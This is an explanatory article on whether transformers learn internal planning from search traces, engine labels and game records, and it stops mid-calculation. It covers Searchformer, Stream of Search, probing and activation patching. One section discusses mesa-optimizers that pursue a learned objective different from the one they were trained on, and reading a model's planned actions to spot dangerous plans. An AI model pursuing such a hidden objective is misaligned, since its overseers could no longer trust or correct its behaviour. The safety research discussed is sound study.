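# Do transformers learn to plan internally from search traces and expert game records?

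## What internal planning is and what the training data look like

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Researchers have also trained transformers on problems that people and computer programs usually solve by planning, such as finding a route through a maze or choosing a chess move. Some of these models do well even though nobody built a planning procedure into them. One possible explanation is internal planning, in which the network computes future moves or states in its intermediate values and uses them to choose the present move, without writing any of this down. The model might instead write out its search as text before it answers. Or it might have learned to estimate the result of a search quickly, much as an experienced player can glance at a position and know that it is lost.

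All three can lead to the same move, so they are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. The training data provide some clues, because search logs, positions labeled with a chess engine's evaluation, and plain game records each preserve a different part of the process that produced them.

### From input to answer

A transformer reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and squares or moves in many game-playing models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from other positions, and a small sub-network then processes each position separately. The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the network converts its final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.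 One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a language model it adds a single token to the text (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). To write a sentence, the program around the model appends each new token to the input and runs the network again.

Next-token training requires only sequences. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This rewards correct predictions, however the network arrives at them. The same is true for networks with other outputs, such as the policy and value networks in many chess programs. A policy network gives a probability for each legal move, and a value network estimates the expected result of the game. Often one network produces both outputs.

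A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats as constant regardless of input length. Each layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. One task with many such steps is to square a number, take the remainder after division by a fixed number, and repeat this forty times. The obvious method needs the thirty-ninth result to compute the fortieth. A model that writes down each result can feed it back into the first layer on the next pass.

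Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point in general terms in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without intermediate text, the network's depth limits how many serial steps it can perform, but writing *T* steps raises that limit to *T*. In their experiments on repeated squaring and two other serial tasks, transformers that answered directly failed or needed many layers, while those that wrote out intermediate steps needed only a few. A model could therefore carry out in writing a search too long for a single forward pass.

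### Search, look-ahead and amortized evaluation

Search means generating several possible courses of action, evaluating where they lead, and comparing them to choose one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the simplest methods as going through the possible states one by one. Larger problems need heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising parts of the tree. According to an appendix to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of planning in a puzzle-playing network, a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a model of which state each action leads to, a heuristic for what to explore next, and a value function for the final choice. In A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, the heuristic adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining.

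For example, in a two-move game, the player chooses A or B, the opponent replies, and the game ends with a result for the player.

| Player's move | First possible reply | Second possible reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −4 | −4 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the player, so each move is worth the minimum of its row. A search computes min(+5, −4) = −4 and min(+1, +2) = +1, compares them, and picks B. The best line for both sides, B followed by the first reply, is called the principal variation.

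Look-ahead requires less than search. It means using a representation of future moves or states to choose the present move, possibly along only one line. A program could follow A, find the reply worth −4, and switch to B because it looks safe, without examining what follows B. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) claims look-ahead but leaves open whether the network searches, because it did not test whether the network compares different lines.

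Now train a network on thousands of such games, each with the correct move attached. It may pick up some visible cue, say that A leaves the queen undefended, and output B without computing either minimum. This is amortized evaluation: a direct learned estimate of what a search would conclude, with the cost of searching paid in training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. There is a family of problems, one for each context *x*, and each has a solution

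$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x).$$

In a game, *x* would be the position, *y* the move, and *f* a measure of how bad the position is after the opponent's best reply. A fully amortized model maps *x* directly to a solution without evaluating *f*, which can be much faster. In one of Amos's examples, the learned model takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch at the same quality.

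Amos also describes semi-amortized models, which do evaluate *f*, usually several times, while improving a candidate answer. One system can therefore combine the categories, and chess systems usually do. Today's strongest engines search over moves and use a neural network's quick estimate to evaluate the positions they reach. A network might do something similar inside a forward pass, combining a step or two of look-ahead with a great deal of judgement learned in training.

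### Three kinds of training data

The two-move game looks quite different in each kind of data:

| Kind of data | What the model would see |
|---|---|
| Search trace | Try A: first reply +5, second reply −4, so A is worth −4. Try B: first reply +1, second reply +2, so B is worth +1. Play B. |
| Engine-labelled position | The starting position, with the label "B", or with the labels "A: −4" and "B: +1" |
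| Game record | B, first reply |

A search trace is a log of a search algorithm's steps, including dead ends, written as a token sequence. Searchformer, a transformer that imitates A\*, and the Stream of Search project both use such logs. Of the three kinds of training data, traces show the most, because they include the options, the order of exploration, and the comparison at the end. But a trace may give a number for each position without showing how the algorithm calculated it. A model trained on traces also learns mainly to *write* a search, which doesn't show what it could do in a single pass. Researchers therefore compare it with a solution-only model, trained on the same problems and solutions without the traces.

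For engine-labelled positions, a strong chess program searches each position, and the dataset includes only the result. The usual input is a FEN string, a line of text that gives the placement of the pieces, the side to move and a few details such as castling rights. The label may be the best move or an estimated chance of winning. ChessBench, the dataset from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), has such an estimate for every legal move. These labels record how bad the rejected moves were but omit the tree of replies that made them bad.

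Some labels come from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of moves from the current position over many rounds. In each round, it follows moves down the tree, favoring those that have scored well or have rarely been tried. It then adds a new position at the end, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update every position along the path. Promising branches get the most visits, and the program normally plays the most visited move. For example, the version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches that an earlier model had run.

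Game records reveal the least about how each move was chosen. The common format, PGN, lists the moves in order, often with the result and the players' ratings. It omits the moves the players considered and rejected, along with every evaluation, and the moves played include blunders. It also omits the board, so a model has to reconstruct it from the moves. Jenner and colleagues cite work in which networks learned to do this for Othello and chess, but they separate it from their own question because tracking the current board involves no future moves. Unlike an isolated label, a game record also shows what happened next. Whether this leads a network to represent future moves early is an empirical question.

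### Telling the explanations apart

Playing strength is the easiest thing to measure. Elo ratings estimate it from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.76 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A rating means little outside the pool of opponents it is based on. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. A rating also reflects only the moves a network plays, so a network using excellent stored estimates could get the same rating as one that searches.

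Unfamiliar positions are more revealing. If the −4 in the example becomes +3, A is worth +3 and a search switches from B to A. A network that relies on the undefended queen stays with B unless its training taught it when that cue fails. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) based their test of planning on this kind of behaviour. They proposed that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from little data, and improve when it has extra time to think. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

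Behavioural tests alone cannot show whether a network plans internally. Most chess games soon reach boards that no training set contains, so a network that plays them well cannot have memorized those boards. It may still have learned an estimate that carries over to new boards without planning ahead.

A commenter on Jenner's blog post about the Leela paper suggested a sharper experiment, which would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, with one tactical pattern removed from the checkmate data but kept in the move data. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by playing the moves through, whereas one that recognizes patterns would never have seen this pattern labelled as mate. Jenner was less sure that the result would be decisive, because a narrow pattern learned for choosing moves might carry over to predicting checkmates if the two outputs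 share most of the network. Jenner also saw a continuous spectrum between pattern recognition and general look-ahead, while the commenter considered them distinct.

If a network plans by simulating moves in successive layers, a deeper network should search further ahead, and its performance should drop on problems that require more steps than it can search. The construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) can search 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead with *k* layers, which gives 5 steps with five layers and 9 with six. A general improvement with depth is weak evidence of planning, because extra layers also help a network compute better heuristics. A sharp drop in performance at a predictable distance would be stronger evidence.

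Researchers can also look for future moves with a probe, a small model trained to predict a given piece of information, such as the move after next, from a network's activations. A capable probe might compute the answer itself, so it needs a baseline. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of their network, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave baseline probes the raw board instead of activations. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn against inferring that the network uses it, and against concluding from a probe's failure that the information is absent.

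Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information it holds. In activation patching, the main method, researchers replace one activation with its value from another input and measure how much the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". Replacing one activation with its value from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower is enough to change the answer to "Paris". In the two-move game, researchers would run the network on the original and on the version with +3, then copy activations from the second run into the first, one at a time. Copying an activation that holds the value of the opponent's reply should push the output from B towards A. However, patching may miss effects spread over many components, as Cruz (2025) notes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess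 neural networks*. Cruz found that probes could read opponents' moves for which patching gave no conclusive evidence.

Bush and colleagues combine these methods to study a recurrent network, not a transformer, that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They define a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. They probed the network for plans, watched the plans change as it computed, and altered them to see whether the network's behaviour changed to match. They concluded that it plans.

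The commenter on Jenner's post again objects to such evidence. A network that merely recognizes a two-move checkmate must also detect whether the rook's future square is free, so disturbing the information on that square would damage its answer too. On this view, probing and patching cannot distinguish look-ahead from elaborate pattern recognition. That seems too strong where one mechanism serves many different positions, which is how Jenner read some of the Leela results, but it is a good reason to combine internal evidence with tests on unfamiliar positions. A wrong move doesn't prove that look-ahead is missing, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines cases in which a chess network's look-ahead may work normally while learned preferences override it.

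### Mesa-optimizers and the case for learned search

Much of the interest in the question comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for good network weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. The definition concerns internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because it does no search.

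The worry is that a model may learn a different objective from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested in mazes with blue doors.

Their argument that training might produce such systems starts from the variety of tasks. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend them on tuning responses in advance, which divides the effort among all *N* situations, or it can spend *f(x)* bits on building a network that performs *x* bits of search whenever it runs. The network can direct all of that search at the situation at hand. Each situation then receives

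$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. With the invented numbers *P* = 100 and *f(x)* = *x*², search adds little when there are only two situations. The best choice is then *x* = 1, which gives a total of 50.5 bits, compared with 50 without search. With twenty situations, the best choice is *x* = 10, which gives 10 bits, compared with 5 without search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that the situations have nothing in common, but real chess positions share a great deal, and a stored estimate makes use of what they share. Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity that a short procedure that solves any maze takes less space to describe than a long list of turns.

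The same paper also discusses considerations that point the other way. Pressure to compute quickly favours heuristics prepared during training, and a fixed number of layers strictly limits how many steps a forward pass can take. Being able to save and recall intermediate results loosens that limit and favours search, and a model has this kind of memory when it writes text and then rereads it. For chess, the paper suggests, fairly boldly, that a plain network trained to play well would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

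Evidence of look-ahead would support part of this picture, but not the claim that the network has an explicit objective. A network can represent the next few moves, and even compare several lines, while using chess-specific rules of thumb to evaluate them and without representing winning anywhere. In the blog post, Jenner considered it quite unlikely that Leela has an explicit, replaceable objective. In the discussion below the post, Jenner added that the results could not show whether the network is really "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually coincides with winning. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search brings a coherent objective with it, but they also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

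Another commenter thought that safety might not depend on the objective. If researchers could read the future actions that justify a system's present one, they could notice a dangerous plan whatever goal the system represents. Jenner agreed but doubted that this would transfer easily from chess, where a stronger engine can supply the correct reason for a move. Researchers have no comparable reference for most systems that act in the real world.

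## What theory says transformers can search, and what each kind of data rewards

Whether a transformer can search is three separate questions. Can some setting of its weights carry out the search? Would gradient descent, the usual training method, find those weights? And does the training data reward a network for searching, or would a shortcut score just as well? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. For example, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with enough layers to work out exactly which points of a graph are connected, but it came to rely on counting each point's neighbours.

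### How far one forward pass can look

In a graph with nine vertices and an arrow from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to 9, getting from 1 to 9 takes eight steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A graph neural network passes information only along edges, so it needs many layers to do this. Transformers can do it with a depth that grows only logarithmically. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains that they need less depth because they are not restricted to the edges. Attention can fetch information from any position in the input.

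So let every vertex keep a list of the vertices it can reach, and let the lists merge. Write $R_r(w)$ for the vertices within $r$ arrows of $w$. Then

$$R_{2r}(w)=\bigcup_{u\in R_r(w)}R_r(u).$$

Any route of up to $2r$ arrows splits into two routes of up to $r$, so $w$ only has to collect the lists of the vertices already on its own list. All the vertices do this at once, in a single layer. On the nine-vertex path, vertex 1's list grows like this:

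| Layer | What the layer does | Vertex 1's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the two ends of each arrow | 1 |
| 2 | Add direct neighbours | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Merge lists | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Merge lists | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | Merge lists | 1 to 9 |

In layer 5, vertex 1 already has vertex 5 on its list, and vertex 5's list runs from 5 to 9, so merging the two extends vertex 1's list to vertex 9. This takes three merges in total, instead of seven single steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) calls this method path-merging and reports finding it in trained transformers.

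The layer numbers follow *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, in which Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi construct a *k*-layer transformer that looks for a route to a target. Its last layer checks the lists of the unvisited vertices one arrow away and moves to one that has the target on its list. That leaves *k* − 3 layers for merging, so the lists reach $2^{k-3}$ arrows, and the move to the neighbour adds one more. This accounts for the look-ahead horizon given earlier,

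$$L=1+2^{k-3},$$

which gives 2 for three layers, 5 for five layers and 33 for eight.

A network with these weights would be planning internally, since it computes where each option leads before it writes a move. But the construction has limitations. Its attention is unmasked, so every position can read later ones, which a text-generating model cannot do. The lists are stored as counts of routes, and merging multiplies these counts, so the bits needed to store each number roughly double with every merging layer. The check also shows only whether an option can reach the goal within the horizon, not how many moves it takes. Suppose *u* has arrows to *v* and to the goal, and *v* also has an arrow to the goal. With a horizon of 2, both options pass, and if *v* comes first in the fixed order, the network takes two moves to reach a goal one move away.

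The constants depend heavily on the set-up. Ye and colleagues study a simplified transformer in which the reach triples with each layer. Attention multiplies three copies of the table of neighbours, one each for the query, the key and the value, so a reach of 1 becomes 3 after one layer and 9 after two. Two layers would settle our nine-vertex path if its edges ran both ways. They also prove that *L* layers with nonnegative weights cannot handle every graph with distances beyond $3^L$. The guarantee in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) covers only up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ vertices with *d* layers, so it takes 27 layers to cover nine vertices. The exponential growth is well established, but no single one of these formulas reliably gives a real model's horizon.

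A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot search large enough graphs in one pass, assuming some widely believed conjectures about computational complexity. This holds even with wider layers, as long as the width grows only polynomially with the input. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) takes this limit from earlier work.

### Writing the search out takes fewer layers

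Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbor if there is one and otherwise returns to the vertex it came from. If a model writes down every move, each forward pass only has to choose the next one. Ma and Sojoudi ask how big a network must be to make that choice. They measure its "representation size", which is how much information one layer can deliver to a single position, as the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of precision.

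For a dense graph on *N* vertices, the final position of a one-layer transformer must receive an amount of information of order $N^2$, even just to name the one vertex that an arrow leads to. The prompt lists each arrow as two tokens, its source and then its target. With only one layer, the target token can't pick up information about its source before the final position reads it. The final position therefore needs enough information about all the targets to answer for whichever arrow turns out to matter, and a dense graph has on the order of $N^2$ arrows.

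A second layer removes the problem. The first layer copies each source onto its target token, so that one token holds the whole arrow, and the second layer chooses the move with two attention heads. The forward head adds 2 to the score of every vertex that the current vertex has an arrow to, and subtracts at least 2 if the search has already visited that vertex. The backtracking head adds 1 to the score of the vertex the search came from. If the current vertex has two children and the search has explored one, the explored child scores 0 or less, the parent 1 and the other child 2, so the search moves to the unexplored child. Once it has explored both, the parent scores highest and the search goes back. This takes a representation size of order $N\log N$. For 100 vertices, leaving out constants, that is about 660, compared with 10,000 for one layer. These figures measure how much information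 a layer must carry and don't imply a saving in parameters or running time.

Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, prove a similar result for strategies that use evaluations. In their set-up, an environment shows the model the children of each node it visits, along with a noisy estimate of that node's value, and the model picks the next node. Three layers are enough to always pick an unvisited node whose parent has the highest estimated value. The first layer marks which nodes the search has visited, the second finds the unvisited ones and attaches their parents' values, and the third takes the maximum. With twelve layers, a transformer can follow UCT, the selection rule used in many versions of MCTS, if it also writes out its path down the tree.

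For a search of *T* visits with up to *B* children each, the widths are 10 + *TB* and 26 + 7*TB*. Fifty visits in a binary tree would need modest widths of 110 and 726, but the proof idealizes the transformer considerably. It drops layer normalization, uses all-or-nothing attention, and lets the sub-network in each layer compute any function. The environment also evaluates the nodes, so the theorem covers choosing a node but not judging how good it is.

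### Whether training finds these weights

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a transformer can learn the two-layer search through training. Their training traces all come from one small graph, relabelled in every possible way. In each trace, the search visits the children of one vertex in turn and backs up after each. Under gradient flow, an idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In their test with 16 vertices, the model learned to choose valid moves in all 64,325 positions from 300 random graphs. It took about 500 times longer to learn positions where an arrow also led back to the previous vertex than to learn the others.

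The proof relies heavily on its assumptions. The copying layer is in place from the start, and training adjusts only the matrices that decide where the second layer attends. The starting values also matter, because under one convention for computing the gradient, the backtracking head never switches on if all the entries in those matrices begin equal. According to an appendix, the result shows that training can also reach the look-ahead construction, but the theorem covers only the two-layer network, which writes out its search rather than looking ahead.

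A model that has learned to write searches may still fail when the searches change shape. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, study this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. They summarize each search trace by twelve numbers, such as the depth of the search tree and how often the search backtracks. The distance $W_1$ between two sets of traces is then the average distance one would have to move these summaries to turn one set into the other. If $R$ is the model's failure rate, they show that

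$$|R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}}|\le K\,W_1+2\varepsilon.$$

*K* is how sharply the failure rate can change with the shape of the search, and *ε* allows for anything not captured by the twelve numbers.

*K* depends on how the model encodes position. With absolute encodings, which number the places in the sequence, the same piece of search looks different when it comes later in a trace. Rotary encodings make attention depend on the distance between tokens, so the shift does no harm. The experiments support this. The rotary model did better in 25 of 27 matched pairs trained on Countdown traces. When Zhang and colleagues shifted all positions by 64, one absolute model changed 28 percent of its choices of where to search next, while one rotary model changed none.

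Their other main result, which is harder to accept, is that any model, however wide, must fail at some minimum rate on search trees deeper than a certain multiple of its number of layers. This follows almost directly from an assumption that one pass can handle only a limited amount of nesting. The assumption cannot hold for every way of writing a search, because Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network backs up correctly from any depth. The experiments also show no sign of such a limit, since the best accuracies with 12, 24 and 48 layers were within one point of each other.

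### What traces and answers reward

Suppose the training data are traces of A\* with a fixed rule for breaking ties. At each step, A\* expands the waiting position with the lowest estimated total distance, so everything written so far determines the next token. A network can predict that token perfectly by carrying out one step of the algorithm, and knowing where the search will be twenty steps later would not improve the prediction. The data therefore reward the network for executing the search, and although they don't prevent it from looking further ahead, they don't reward it for doing so.

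Training on answers alone demands much more of the network. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, use a task with two separate chains of arrows, in which the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given vertex. Under a standard complexity conjecture, they prove that for any fixed number of layers, there are chains long enough that no weights can reliably give the answer in one step. Even on shorter chains, the answer provides little signal for learning the intermediate steps. A network that correctly follows six of eight arrows still has to guess between the two ends, so its expected loss is ln 2, about 0.69, the same as before it learned to follow any.

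The rough argument, parts of which need correcting, is that training on search traces makes search easy to learn but leaves the model no search to do internally, while training on answers alone requires internal search but gives no training signal for the intermediate steps.

The claim about partial success holds for a single hard problem but often fails for a whole dataset, because a network that can follow two arrows solves the problems that need only two and can build from there. Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse models that may write intermediate steps and are rewarded only for their final answer. They prove that training time grows polynomially with the length of the chain if enough of the problems are easy. If every problem needs a number of steps proportional to the chain's length, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. They saw the same pattern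 in a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems of difficulty 15. Training on problems of that difficulty alone gave 52.9 percent accuracy, and mixing in all the easier ones gave 96.2 percent. These models wrote out their steps, so the result is evidence that rewarding answers can produce written reasoning, but it does not show that a single pass would learn to search.

The graph-connectivity experiments of Ye and colleagues come closer, because their network has to predict in one pass whether each pair of vertices is connected. It therefore gets credit for nearby pairs before it can handle distant ones. Their analysis splits what the network learns into a part that merges neighbourhoods and a part that guesses that pairs with many neighbours are connected. Training on disconnected graphs discourages this guessing. Training on connected graphs that are too spread out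 for the network's layers encourages it, because the network has no other way to get the distant pairs right. When they removed such graphs from the training data, a two-layer transformer that had failed on pairs of separate chains learned to handle them. Training only on graphs that were too easy also failed. A transformer can therefore learn an internal search procedure from answers if its layers can solve most of the training problems.

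Answers written as whole paths have a different weakness, which is that they can give a model little incentive to plan. In one example, several arms of eight arrows leave a common centre, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Only the first vertex requires looking ahead. During ordinary training the network sees the correct beginning of the answer, so it can get the other seven vertices by following one arrow at a time. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this the Clever Hans cheat and finds that, once the network has learned it, the remaining signal may be too weak to teach the first vertex. Models could learn that vertex when the training hid the earlier part of the answer, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently.

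Training adds up the loss over the whole sequence, so errors on later tokens also adjust what the network computes at earlier positions. The argument about traces overlooks this by treating each token separately. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) uses the term pre-caching for when a network prepares information early because a later token will need it. It reports little pre-caching in the small language model GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined which features help Google's Gemma 2 predict tokens up to five places ahead. Pre-cached features helped less than those the network uses for its immediate prediction, which suggests that apparent look-ahead comes mostly from features useful now also being useful later. In an A\* trace, pre-caching would help if some later step were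 too long to compute in one pass, but it would add little if every step fit comfortably into a few layers.

Traces also omit some steps, which the network then has to compute itself. Kim and colleagues trained models on path-based searches without showing them the path the algorithm had taken down the tree. The models matched the algorithm's overall results, but their next-move probabilities were further from the algorithm's than in the simpler searches. The researchers attribute this partly to the missing steps and partly to randomness in the algorithms. A trace that ends with the solution written from start to goal has a similar gap. To write the solution's first move, the model may have to follow the discovered route back from the goal in one pass.

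Random tie-breaking changes very little, even though the text so far no longer determines the next token. If A\* picks at random between two equally promising positions, the best possible prediction is 50 percent each, with a loss of ln 2. Working out which position leads to the goal would not lower that loss, because the random choice does not depend on the goal. The network only has to identify the tied positions, which is still one step of the algorithm. Ma and Sojoudi encounter the same situation when a vertex has several unexplored children. Their training loss cannot reach zero, yet the network learns to give nearly all its probability to valid moves.

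Keeping only the shortest search traces would reward a network for looking ahead, which the original algorithm's unfiltered traces do not. Suppose researchers generate many random traces, keep the shortest, and find that the search in those took the better of two tied positions 90 percent of the time. A network that could identify the better position would have an average loss of about 0.33 on such choices, against 0.69 for one that could not.

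Chess data mostly provide answers without search traces, but an engine's evaluation gives more partial credit than a yes-or-no label. If the engine estimates a 70 percent chance of winning, a network that estimates 60 percent is closer than one that estimates 20. Every improvement in judgement lowers the loss, whether or not the network looks ahead, so these labels reward amortized evaluation from the beginning of training. Look-ahead lowers the loss further only if it improves on estimates that are already good. In game records, the later moves are also training targets, so a network could gain by working out a plan early and reusing it.

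## Training models to write out a search

Researchers who train a network to imitate a planning program usually keep only the moves the program chose. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) also kept the search steps that led to those moves. In their simplest experiment, a program solved mazes by breadth-first search, which spreads out evenly from the start until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. Each time the search spread by one step, they saved a snapshot of the map with the visited cells marked. A convolutional network (a type suited to grids, not a transformer) learned to predict each snapshot from the one before. In a new maze, it produced successive snapshots until the route back reached the agent's cell, which gave the next move.

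Trained on at most 40 mazes, this network scored 100 percent on new ones. Networks trained only on the moves did almost perfectly on the mazes they had seen but scored 0 percent on new 32-by-32 mazes. Another version chose its move directly and had to predict the snapshots as a side task. That helped in small mazes but not in large ones, so the network had to go through the search steps before answering, not just see them in training.

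Yang and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate Monte Carlo tree search on a set of simplified Atari games. Logging the whole search tree was impractical, so they kept only the best line the search found, and the transformer learned to write that line backwards, from the final state to the first move. This is look-ahead without search, because the data contain no rejected options. Later projects included the rejected options too.

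### A\* as a sequence of tokens

A\* always explores the place *n* with the lowest estimated total distance, written

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where *g* counts the steps from the start and *h* estimates the steps remaining. In a maze, *h* can be the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, ignoring walls. The places A\* has found but not yet explored make up the frontier. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, turned this procedure into text. Their log has a "create" line whenever a place joins the frontier and a "close" line whenever A\* explores one. In their 3×3 example, the start is at 0 2 and the goal at 1 0:

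| Trace line | *g* | *h* | *f* | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | The start joins the frontier |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | A\* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | It finds one free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | It explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | It finds a cell |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | It finds another, equally promising |
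| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | It explores the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | It finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | It selects the goal and stops |

The plan that follows is 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0. A\* never explores 1 1, although a route through that cell would have been just as short. The log omits A\*'s record of which cell led to which, so a model has to reconstruct the route from the coordinates and costs.

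### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on puzzles like this one. Some learned to write the trace and then the plan, while the solution-only models learned to write just the plan. When A\* broke ties by a fixed rule, each maze had only one correct trace. The trace-trained models reproduced it exactly on more than 90 percent of the test mazes, even though the traces ran to thousands of tokens.

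The solution-only models needed much more data. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, their accuracy dropped sharply, and adding parameters barely helped. Even the smallest trace-trained model, with 15 million parameters, did better than a much larger solution-only one, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. Lehnert and colleagues emphasize that traces cut the number of training puzzles needed by a factor of ten. But traces made each response 10 to 100 times longer, so a tenth of the puzzles still supplied at least as many training tokens.

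The harder test was Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where one wrong push can rule out any solution. The puzzles had two boxes on a 7×7 grid. Some traces reached almost 100,000 tokens, and the researchers kept only those of up to 10,000. The results on 200 new puzzles were:

| Model | Parameters | Any valid plan | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45M | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trace-trained | 45M | 92.5% | 90.8% |
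| Searchformer, after three rounds | 45M | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution-only | 175M | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Trace-trained | 175M | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | 757M | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Searchformer is the 45M-parameter trace-trained model after further training on shorter traces it generated itself. It finds optimal plans slightly more often than a solution-only model 17 times its size. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, or three puzzles in 200, and the two models' rates have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.2 points. The larger model finds a valid plan slightly more often.

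Transformers can solve these puzzles without writing out a search. As the solution-only models grew, the share of their plans that were optimal rose from 86.8 to 92.2 percent. The largest model may be searching in its activations, or it may have learned better estimates of which push to make next. The scores fit both explanations.

The scoring also makes the solution-only results harder to interpret. Every model wrote 64 responses to each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as optimally solved if any of them contained an optimal plan. Four directions of movement allow at most 64 ways to play the first three moves. A model with only a rough idea of how to begin could therefore try many openings, and the researchers would pick out the one that worked.

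### Training on shorter traces

To get shorter traces, Lehnert and colleagues first had A\* break ties at random and explore neighbouring states in random order, so the model learned to produce many different traces for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 responses to each training puzzle and took the shortest one with an optimal plan. If it was shorter than the original trace, they replaced the original with it in the training data. They trained the model on the new data for 10,000 more steps, then repeated the process with the improved model, for three rounds in all.

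The final model's traces were on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A\* on puzzles it solved optimally. Accuracy rose from 90.8 to 93.5 percent in the first round and improved little in the second and third, while the traces kept getting shorter.

Selecting for short traces favors networks that better predict where a search will lead, so part of the saving could come from better choices between tied states. But as long as *h* never overestimates, A\* must explore every reachable state whose *f* is below the cost of the best solution, regardless of how it breaks ties. A model could skip those states only by departing from A\*. The reported averages do not separate these two kinds of saving, and a better learned estimate could produce either without look-ahead.

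A shorter trace may also be an invalid search. The researchers ignored the trace when checking whether a plan was optimal, so a model could leave out a necessary step and still get full credit. Later experiments with deliberately corrupted traces test how much the content of the trace matters. Fewer steps also don't mean less computation, because each token requires a pass through a network with 45 million parameters, while A\* does only a little arithmetic per step.

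### Stream of Search

A\* traces show one algorithm at work. In *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained a model on several at once, using the number puzzle Countdown. With four numbers, the first step has six possible pairs and four operations, which gives 24 options. The next step has 12 and the last has 4, so there are up to

$$24\times12\times4=1{,}152$$

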